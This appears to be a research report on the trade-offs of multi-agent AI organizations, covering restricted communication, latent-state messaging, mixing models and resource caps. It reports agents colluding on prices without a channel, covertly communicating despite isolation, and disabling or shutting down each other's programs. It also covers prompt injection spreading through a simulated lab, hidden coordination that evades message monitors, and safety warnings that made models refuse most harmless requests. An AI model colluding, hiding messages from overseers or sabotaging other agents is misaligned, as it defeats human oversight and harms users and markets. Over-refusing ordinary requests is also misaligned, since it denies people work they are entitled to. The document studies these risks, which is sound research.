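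Turns may not be a fair measure. Kim and colleagues report that all systems were matched at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but also that the single agent achieved three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralized team, with nearly the same success rate. These statements can both be true only if the systems were matched on the tokens they were allowed, not the tokens they used. Successes per token give premiums of −44, −37 and +11 percent, close to those from turns. The researchers also used one overhead figure per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so the premium for a particular kind of work remains unknown.

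The 44 percent saving also depends on a firm noticing failures and being able to succeed by trying again. On the planning benchmark, the no-contact team succeeded 17 percent of the time and the decentralized team 33 percent. Some of the tasks behind that difference may be impossible without contact, however often the agents try.

In the study, error amplification was 17.2 times for the no-contact team and 4.4 times for the centralized team. This measure uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often a team fails than a single agent. The no-contact team failed on 63.0 percent of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53.4 percent.

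The study's regression predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. In it, error amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Only its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022). The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it. A simpler version with only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little.

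The regression identified the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark were hard to predict. The best-supported finding is that adding agents tends to make results worse when a single agent already solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

### Why fewer links can save money or ruin the result

Communication uses resources that agents could spend on the task, and the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents to the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Under a fixed budget, each agent soon has little left for its own reasoning as the team grows. The formula is based on averages across arrangements, so it is only a rough guide to any one team.

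The number of messages doesn't explain the differences between teams that communicate. Multiplying messages per turn by turns gives about eleven messages per task for the decentralized, centralized and hybrid teams. But the hybrid team took 44 turns, and its rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the centralized team and 3.2 percent for the decentralized one. A firm may therefore save more by simplifying who talks to whom than by limiting the number of messages.

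Agents can work without contact if the task divides well into separate parts. In the financial benchmark, one agent can study regulatory news, another can study company filings, and a third can study the effects on operations. None of them needs the others' findings until someone combines the results, so the no-contact team achieved most of the possible gain.

In Minecraft, each step changes what is available for the next. To craft a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft, though only the third agent's work was necessary. Dividing the job accounted for most of the drop in performance here. Removing the links between agents lowered performance further, presumably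 because agents no longer learned what the others had done.

Some of the loss in the no-contact team came from a lack of checks. A coordinator can reject a faulty result, but this team's aggregator accepted everything. The rate at which agents overlooked facts they had already established was 24.1 percent without contact and 8.3 percent with a coordinator. An organization could keep its agents apart and still compare their answers at the end, for example by a vote. Kim and colleagues left out such a comparison to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so their figures probably overstate the loss from separation in a well-designed organization.

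### Searching together or alone

Later experiments with stronger models show how easily the effect of restricting communication can be confused with the effect of assigning agents their targets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two versions of a search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. In one, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose their own targets. They found 266 vulnerabilities and used 27 million tokens. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code, found 21 vulnerabilities and used 6.5 million tokens.

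That works out at about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents. Much of the difference was due to the independent agents' narrower search area rather than their isolation. Anthropic had told them to look only inside the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's findings lay outside those directories. For the core directories alone, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

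The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so a firm that wants to find as many as possible might use both. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform isolated work in the future. Isolated agents could avoid the handicap of assigned areas by picking their own targets, but agents running on the same model tend to make identical choices and might all search the same places.

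Vulnerability search suits isolated agents because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had swarms of up to 80 agents build an online fantasy game, whose parts depend on each other. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents edited the same files, and most of their changes conflicted and never entered the final program. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes entered the program, but mainly because agents hardly touched each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

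Shen and colleagues found that connectivity barely changed the scores of their AI consultancy. A limit on communication would probably also have had little effect on the performance of the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms, whose agents already worked almost separately. It could have hurt Sonnet 5's swarm more, because its agents cooperated more. If later models cooperate as Sonnet 5 does, limits that barely affect one generation's performance may considerably reduce the next generation's.

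### Facts spread over several agents

A fact that only one agent knows can influence a group's decision only if that agent shares it and the others believe it. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, while the facts known to just one agent favored the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

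Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models were right between 17 and 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups did worse than a coin toss, which was possible because the shared facts were chosen to mislead. Shared facts will seldom be this misleading in ordinary decisions.

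The agents could talk freely, so the loss came from dividing the information among them. In an organization that limits memory and also restricts messages, the decisive fact would be even less likely to reach the vote. Retrying also helps little, because the firm gets no sign that the group chose wrongly. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that better models can greatly reduce this loss, although even the best groups did worse than one fully informed agent.

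### Coordination without messages

Restricting communication between agents is expected to prevent them from conspiring. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public board where the offers appeared.

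Identical prices do not prove collusion, since sellers with identical costs also charge the same price in textbook competition. Such prices harm buyers only if they stay above the competitive level. Anthropic counts the behavior as collusion, and if that is right, the restriction did not prevent collusion, whatever drawbacks it had. Drexler's analysis predicts this failure, because the agents made repeated decisions and could observe each other's actions. An operator could delay or blur the public prices, but buyers would then have worse information too. In the July 2026 incident, supposedly isolated agents also found a way to communicate.

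Agents that cannot communicate with each other can also do damage by accident. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 requests per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A shared forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent this, though Anthropic cautions that whether it would depends on the model and its instructions.

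A lack of contact can also make agents hostile. Anthropic asked three agents to convert the same program to three different programming languages and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs.

Some agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They left apologies and proposals in files, cleaned up their malicious code and agreed on a truce. Runs with Mythos 5 ended this way 98 percent of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. An operator who blocked even these improvised messages would have removed the means of ending the conflict. A ban on contact may therefore increase expected harm when several agents can change the same system.

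### Distrust, links and attacks

An operator can also make agents more suspicious of the messages they receive, instead of cutting the links between them. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects cooperation. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words. The researchers counted a run as robust if no explosion followed. To measure cooperation, they separately gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

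They tried two warnings in the agents' instructions and two "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The passive versions taught agents to refuse, and the active ones also to stop the message from spreading. The averages across models were:

| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
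| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings generally made agents safer but much less cooperative. The effect was most extreme in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the active warning, all 36 of its runs ended without an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7 percent of harmless requests, down from 91.7 percent. With GPT-3.5, however, the warnings lowered robustness from 86.1 percent to 72.2 and 66.7 percent. The active vaccine provided the best average protection without measurably reducing cooperation, so the "tax" in the paper's title depends on the choice of defense.

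These figures are only a rough guide to the effects of restricting communication. The defenses changed how agents handled messages but removed none of the links between agents, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Acceptance of unusual requests is also a poor measure of completed work, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. If one request in twenty were unusual in this way, the passive warning would lower acceptance across all requests by less than two percentage points.

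Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, changed the links themselves. They also measured success on ordinary tasks alongside success on harmful tasks that a malicious user requested. With GPT-4o and four specialist agents, the results for browsing and programming were:

| Arrangement | Harmful browsing tasks completed | Ordinary browsing tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
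|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coordinator only | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| All agents connected | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

In browsing tasks, letting agents communicate only with a coordinator improved ordinary work compared with connecting them all, but it also more than quadrupled the share of harmful tasks they completed. A specialist told only to click a button can't see that the click is part of something harmful. Fully connected agents saw the whole request and refused more often. In programming tasks, the most dangerous arrangement was a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, possibly because a harmful request looks like a normal specification to later agents once it has passed through a design stage.

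The differences in ordinary success are small in absolute terms. In browsing, the fall from 97.6 to 81.0 percent amounts to seven of the 42 ordinary tasks. When Hagag and colleagues let the connected agents read each other's complete history, ordinary browsing success rose to 97.6 percent, eliminating that loss, while harmful completions rose only from 7 to 8 percent. In programming, shared history increased the connected team's ordinary success and reduced its harmful completions.

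But more communication did not reliably protect against a malicious user. The fully connected team completed slightly more harmful coding tasks than the team with only a coordinator. In a third set of tests, on desktop computer use, shared history raised the connected team's harmful completions from 6 to 8 of 44 tasks (13.6 to 18.2 percent). Hagag and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is safest in every setting, so a firm would have to test its own. The tests did not cover the separate threat of agents conspiring with each other. The choice of arrangement may also matter less with better-trained models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of harmful browsing tasks and no harmful coding tasks, however the researchers divided the work among its agents.

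### The price of readable messages

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the overhead of teams to putting reasoning into words, and they note that exchanging internal states directly could change their results. A language model represents what it has processed as long lists of numbers. To communicate in text, it converts these numbers into words one token at a time, and the receiving model converts the words back into numbers.

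*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu et al., 2025) presents LatentMAS, a method in which agents pass each other internal values instead of words, and only the last agent writes text. Normally, a model uses its last internal state to choose a token, then takes that token as its next input. In LatentMAS, the state itself becomes the next input, after a small adjustment that makes it resemble an ordinary input. The agent repeats this for up to 80 steps, then passes its key-value cache, which holds the intermediate values for everything it has processed, to the next agent to continue from.

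The researchers compared LatentMAS with teams that passed their reasoning on in text, using nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. In a chain of four agents, LatentMAS was on average four times as fast, produced 70.8 percent fewer output tokens and was 2.8 percent more accurate. In a team of specialists with a summarizer, it was 4.3 times as fast, with 83.7 percent fewer tokens and 4.6 percent higher accuracy. The abstract's larger accuracy gain of 14.6 percent is over a single agent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a single agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B took 813 seconds and the text chain took 5,771. The LatentMAS chain took 854, so direct exchange removed nearly all of the time that teamwork had added.

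Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models through a small trained network that translates one model's cache into a form the other can use. Their method was on average 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text and about 3.1 to 5.4 percent more accurate. In one example, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the first model to write an 80-token message. Direct transfer took 445 milliseconds.

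If rivals' agents communicated as LatentMAS agents do, a firm that insisted on text as a safeguard would need more than four times as much running time, going by the LatentMAS averages. Requiring only readable messages would probably add less time, because the text teams in this comparison also did all their reasoning in text. They sometimes used more than 20,000 tokens, while LatentMAS agents needed fewer than 50 silent steps to do as well. Agents could in principle reason silently and then write each other short readable messages, which would keep part of the time saving. But an inspector would then see the agents' conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

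Direct exchange also adds overhead. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) notes that when agents pass on their full caches, the caches make up most of what they communicate, and it proposes compressing them. Output token counts don't include this data, so the reduction in tokens overstates the gain in efficiency.

Requiring agents to communicate in text makes it possible to inspect what they send each other. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that a checker who sees only visible summaries can't directly audit the hidden states that another agent uses. An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how much such a check can miss. They had a model read worked examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache. Accuracy was still 62.3 percent, compared with 63.4 percent when that part was kept and 58.4 percent when the model had never seen the examples. The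 values stored for the question had absorbed most of the examples' benefit, so an operator who deletes a forbidden passage from a cache can't assume that its influence is gone.

Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" that turns silent reasoning into text. This helps developers find errors, but the next agent still acts on the original states rather than the text, and the translation may leave something out. Their theoretical estimate is that silent reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter model can be up to 471 times as efficient as text. If a single silent step can hold as much as several hundred tokens, a complete translation would be long, and producing it routinely would cancel much of the efficiency gain.

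Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can hide coordination in exchanges that look exactly like harmless ones, even when an overseer reads every message. Length limits and fixed fields leave less room for hidden coordination, but they may also prevent an agent from including something the receiver needs. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to explain in words where another should insert a paragraph, and they consider rigid templates too inflexible for open-ended work. They did not measure how much a template hinders the work.

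The experiments so far used small open models on self-contained questions, which is far from an AI organization that works for days with tools and files. Technical obstacles also help keep messages readable for now. *SkillMem* (2026) builds on LatentMAS and hands over caches in the same way. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained connector, but its method works only between models whose caches have the same dimensions, and it was tested on a single model family. A firm that mixes models from several developers, or buys access through a service that returns only text, can't easily exchange caches, so it gives up little by keeping its agents' messages readable. A developer that runs its own models could switch much more easily.

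## Mixing different models

An organization that mixes models fills its roles with models from different developers, or at least from separate training runs, so that a single flaw is less likely to affect every agent. The agents keep all their context, memory and messages. The drawbacks are that the organization has to use some models it would not have picked on merit, and has to buy, connect and test all of them.

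### Organizations made of copies

In its swarm experiments, Anthropic found that copies of a model can make similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

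Duplicate stories waste only some computation. Conformity does more damage when many agents decide at once how to use a shared resource or whether to take a risk, because most of them will make the same bad decision. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. It didn't report results from a mixed swarm, so we don't know how much of the conformity a second developer's model would have removed.

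Copies may also cooperate more easily against their overseers, which is why Drexler listed diverse actors among the conditions that hinder collusion. There is little evidence that they do. Agents matched each other's prices in Anthropic's pricing game, but that experiment also had no comparison group of different models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players gain individually by betraying each other but lose if all do so, the agents settled on the same strategy but did not cooperate, and all defected at the same time.

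### What mixing costs

If one developer has the best model for a job, using any other model lowers quality and may also weaken security. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, the older GPT-4o completed far more harmful tasks than GPT-5.4.

Models from different developers also need a common interface. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested teams of models from four developers using one harness with a shared list of tools, and software that handled failed calls and counted tokens the same way for every model. A firm that mixes models has to build or adopt a similar system.

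Different models can't share a cache. If a checker runs on the same model as the writer and its context begins with the same text, it can often read the writer's history at the cached price. A checker from another developer has to process that history uncached, so its first reading costs ten times as much at the Opus 4.6 prices given earlier.

Mixing models also requires more testing. With m models and r roles, a firm has mʳ ways to assign models to roles, so four models give 16 options for two roles and 64 for three. In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1.7 million evaluations of 27 models to find the best one for each function in each field. Once they had the results, putting the chosen models into a team took less than a minute. They also tried five plausible mixes without using the results. On a set of mathematics problems, three did slightly better than the best uniform team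 and one did slightly worse, but the fifth solved only 24.8 percent. Jiang and colleagues propose measuring which role most limits the team's performance and testing new models only in that role, though each new model version still requires more tests.

### A vote among three models

Suppose three agents answer the same question, and the organization gets it right if at least two of them do.

| Accuracy of the three models | How their errors are related | Accuracy of the vote |
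|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | Always err together | 90.0% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | Independent | 97.2% |
| 90%, 80%, 80% | Independent | 92.8% |
| 90%, 75%, 75% | Independent | 90.0% |
| 90%, 70%, 70% | Independent | 86.8% |
| 90%, 80%, 80% | All fail on the same 5% of questions, otherwise independent | 91.3% |
| 90%, 80%, 80% | All fail on the same 8% of questions, otherwise independent | 90.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 80% | All fail on the same 10% of questions, otherwise independent | 88.9% |

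Suppose the best of three models has accuracy p, the other two each have accuracy q, and their errors are independent. A majority vote does better than the best model when that model is wrong and both others are right, which has probability (1 − p)q². It does worse when the best model is right and both others are wrong, which has probability p(1 − q)². If the best model is 90 percent accurate and the others are 80 percent accurate, the vote gains 6.4 percentage points and loses 3.6. If the others are only 70 percent accurate, it gains 4.9 and loses 8.1.

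If all answers cost the same, the safeguard premium compared with three identical copies is −3 percent with the stronger partners and 3.7 percent with the weaker ones. Diversity pays while the gap in ability is small and costs when it is large. The two effects cancel out when

(q / (1 − q))² = p / (1 − p).

If the best model is 90 percent accurate, it is right nine times for every error, so its partners must be right at least three times for every error, or 75 percent of the time. If the best model is 99 percent accurate, its partners need to be about 91 percent accurate.

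Correlated errors reduce the gain. If the three models' errors were independent, all three would fail on 0.4 percent of questions. If they all fail on 5 percent, more than half of the 2.8-point gain disappears, and at 8 percent none is left. In the last row of the table, the weaker models miss every question that the best one misses, so they can never correct it and sometimes outvote it when it is right.

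### Errors that developers have in common

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

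On the Helm leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture 7.6, while the same rise in accuracy added about 1.4. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

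Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Its cause is still unknown.

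Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). Judges also favored unrelated models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For an organization that uses a second model as a checker, one from another developer is therefore useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks, which the organization has to measure.

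Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independence is left. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of further judges like them could raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

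Kohli's questions may exaggerate the problem, because human annotators disagreed on many of them and the majority answer counted as correct. But the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that when models' errors are equally correlated, some error can remain that no vote removes, however many models are added.

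As a safeguard, a panel of different models should be compared with a panel of copies that always err together, which would be worth one vote however many copies it had. By Kohli's formula, two different models are worth 1.4 votes and three are worth 1.7. Most of the protection comes from the first few models, as five judges provided 90 percent of the independence of nine. Even unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel was wrong on 9 percent of the questions on which all nine judges agreed.

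Voting rarely turns this remaining independence into better results. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 possible trios from 30 models. In every trio, the best model got some questions wrong that the other two models could answer between them, but the vote beat the best model in only 10 percent of trios. A firm can't be sure in advance which model is best. When Kim picked the best model using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19 percent of trios.

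Tests in specialized fields give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a vote among them scored only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among only the strongest models does less harm. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the top three models together scored 90.0 percent, the same as the best one alone. The top five and the top seven each scored 91.1 percent, a gain of about four questions out of 359.

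### Several models or several answers from one

The copies in the voting example always err together, but a real model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a firm can get some variety by asking its best model several times.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over which kind of variety is better. In its method, several models answer a question, and models in the next layer read all the answers and write improved ones. Using only openly available models, the method scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4 Omni.

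Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models was responsible. They gave the same aggregating model either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the best of them. It scored 59.1 percent with the mixed answers and 65.7 percent with the single model's answers. Wang and colleagues had also tried using a single model and got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that Wang's team used a weaker model.

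The best of the six models scored 53.1 percent alone, while the others ranged from 25.4 to 43.9. Across about 70 mixtures on each of three tests, results improved with both the average quality of the answers and their diversity. But an increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with 1.4 to 3.2 times as much improvement as an increase of one standard deviation in diversity.

When the models were equally good, mixing them and using only one gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66 percent on a general knowledge test. Combining six answers from Llama raised the score to 71.3 percent, six from Qwen to 69.0, and three from each to 70.7. The firm would have lost about half a point by mixing instead of choosing Llama, but gained 1.7 points by mixing instead of choosing Qwen. In a related experiment, adding Llama to 30 answers from Qwen raised accuracy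 by around 2 percent, while adding a model about five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 percent. Under the voting formula, a partner with independent errors could be about eight points weaker at this level before lowering accuracy. The tolerable gap may have been smaller here because the models' errors were correlated, although an aggregator that writes a new answer does not work exactly like a vote.

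Ye and colleagues found a clear advantage for teams that mix models by function. They gave each function, such as planning, answering or evaluating, to a model that had done well at it, instead of collecting answers to the same question from different models. In four team designs, the mixed team scored 2.3 to 5.7 points more than the best uniform team, averaged over five fields. If both teams cost the same per attempt, the premium for mixing is −4 to −9 percent. Part of the lead came from using different models in different fields. Their scores imply that the lead would shrink to between 1.8 and 3.5 points if the uniform team could also change its model from field to field.

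According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a diverse team did far better than a uniform one when a judge selected the final answer, but had no advantage when the agents voted. A judge can pick a right answer that only one agent gave, while a majority vote would reject it. Software projects often have automatic tests that can serve as the judge, but a consultancy usually has to rely on another model's opinion.

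Voting can still work when the members are well matched. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixing models improved results on a formal logic test under both voting and debate. With eight agents, mixing beat the best single model by up to 14.28 points, but the test covers one narrow subject and a gain this large is unusual. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixed teams of 30 debating agents agreed less than uniform ones, and their effective number of agents had a higher ceiling. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that teams chosen for both quality and complementary errors beat teams chosen for quality alone. Safety rules should also emphasize complementary errors more than different developers.

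### What diversity costs with current models

Jiang and colleagues report the clearest costs, from experiments with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. In one test, a planner wrote a plan for a task that required choosing and using tools, a verifier criticized the plan, and an executor carried it out. The last column is the cost per task divided by the success rate.

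| Planner | Verifier | Executor | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 | $0.047 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 | $0.066 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 | $0.040 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 | $0.105 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 | $0.183 |

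The best mixed team has a premium of −75 percent over using GPT-5.4 in every role, and 16 percent over using MiniMax-M2.7 in every role. A firm that would otherwise use MiniMax-M2.7 might still prefer the mixed team, because it would pay one cent more per task and avoid about 11 failures in 100 tasks. The extra spending is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about nine cents. However, this team was the best of several combinations, so luck may account for part of its lead. With the planner and verifier swapped, the premium over MiniMax-M2.7 alone rises to 66 percent.

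The wrong combination of models can do much worse than uniform teams. Jiang and colleagues also tested every pairing of planner and executor, comparing each with the same budget split between the two uniform teams. On software repair, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above that baseline, while Opus 4.6 as planner with GLM-5.1 as executor scored 36 points below it. On questions about financial documents, where the four models were about equally good, no pairing raised or lowered accuracy much.

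The three uniform teams in the table are within 3.7 points of each other. By the voting formula, a model that scores 72.4 percent could have independent partners more than ten points weaker before they lowered the result. On this kind of work, the gap in ability therefore adds little to the cost of mixing models, and the gap in running costs, which is more than fourfold here, adds more. Ability matters more in software repair, where a team of only MiniMax-M2.7 solved about 20 percent of the tasks and one that combined it with GPT-5.4 as executor solved 48.1 percent. A rule that kept the stronger model out of the executor role could more than double the cost per success. These are spring 2026 models, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones, so the gaps may have changed.

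If the performance gaps between developers' models narrow, organizations will lose less performance by mixing them. Mixing may also protect less, if models' mistakes keep becoming more alike as the models improve.

A firm can limit the cost by using another developer's model only as a verifier, where it adds the most protection. The executor typically cost six times as much as the planner because it reads the results of every tool it uses, whereas a verifier reads only a short plan. But a verifier improved results substantially only if it was the better planner. When GLM-5.1 checked plans by GPT-5.4, success was 5.1 points lower than with no verifier. A firm whose best model does the work has to choose a weaker verifier, which may flag faults in sound plans. However, Jiang and colleagues' verifiers looked for gaps in plans, not for misconduct, and recognizing misconduct may require less skill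 than improving a plan.

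## Caps on resources and permissions

A verifier can miss misconduct whichever model it runs on. Caps on an agent's resources, or on its permission to use tools and data, limit how much harm the agent can do when the verifier misses something.

| Cap | What it should prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Long projects that nobody approved | Newer models do more with the same number |
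| Computing time | Use of the firm's hardware for other purposes | Faster hardware does more per hour |
| Money | Runaway bills and purchases of outside services | Much harmful work is cheap |
| Number of agents | Agents starting more agents than anyone can follow | A few agents can still do a lot |
| Length of a run | Plans that take a long time to mature | Agents can fit much work into an hour |
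| Tools and data | Actions outside an agent's role, and dangerous combinations of abilities | Agents can act through one another |

Hyland and colleagues warn that delegating work can recombine abilities that permission caps have separated. They also argue that one can't judge an agent's ability apart from its permissions. A powerful planner that can't execute anything may be acceptable, while a weak executor with too many permissions may be dangerous.

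Software outside the agent has to enforce a resource cap. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models that knew the cost of tool calls and their remaining budget did not reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose.

### Success against spending

A resource cap lowers performance to the extent that more tokens would raise the success rate. A cap set where the success rate has stopped rising has almost no effect on performance, while a lower cap prevents the organization from completing some tasks that it could have completed with more tokens.

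The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed measurements. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with far more tokens than usual. The harness compacted the context when it grew too long, and the models could submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from the upper end of the typical published range to the study's limit.

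| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

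With a cap of 16 million tokens, a software firm would therefore lose very little performance on tasks like these, but with a cap of 1 million it could lose a lot. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. In medicine, a cap at the usual budget barely reduced performance.

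The gains in mathematics are uncertain, because that test had only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On most benchmarks, the researchers also counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, so a firm would benefit as much only if it could tell which answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they were not.

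A token cap rules out the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long one uses billions. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering. One simulated exercise would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

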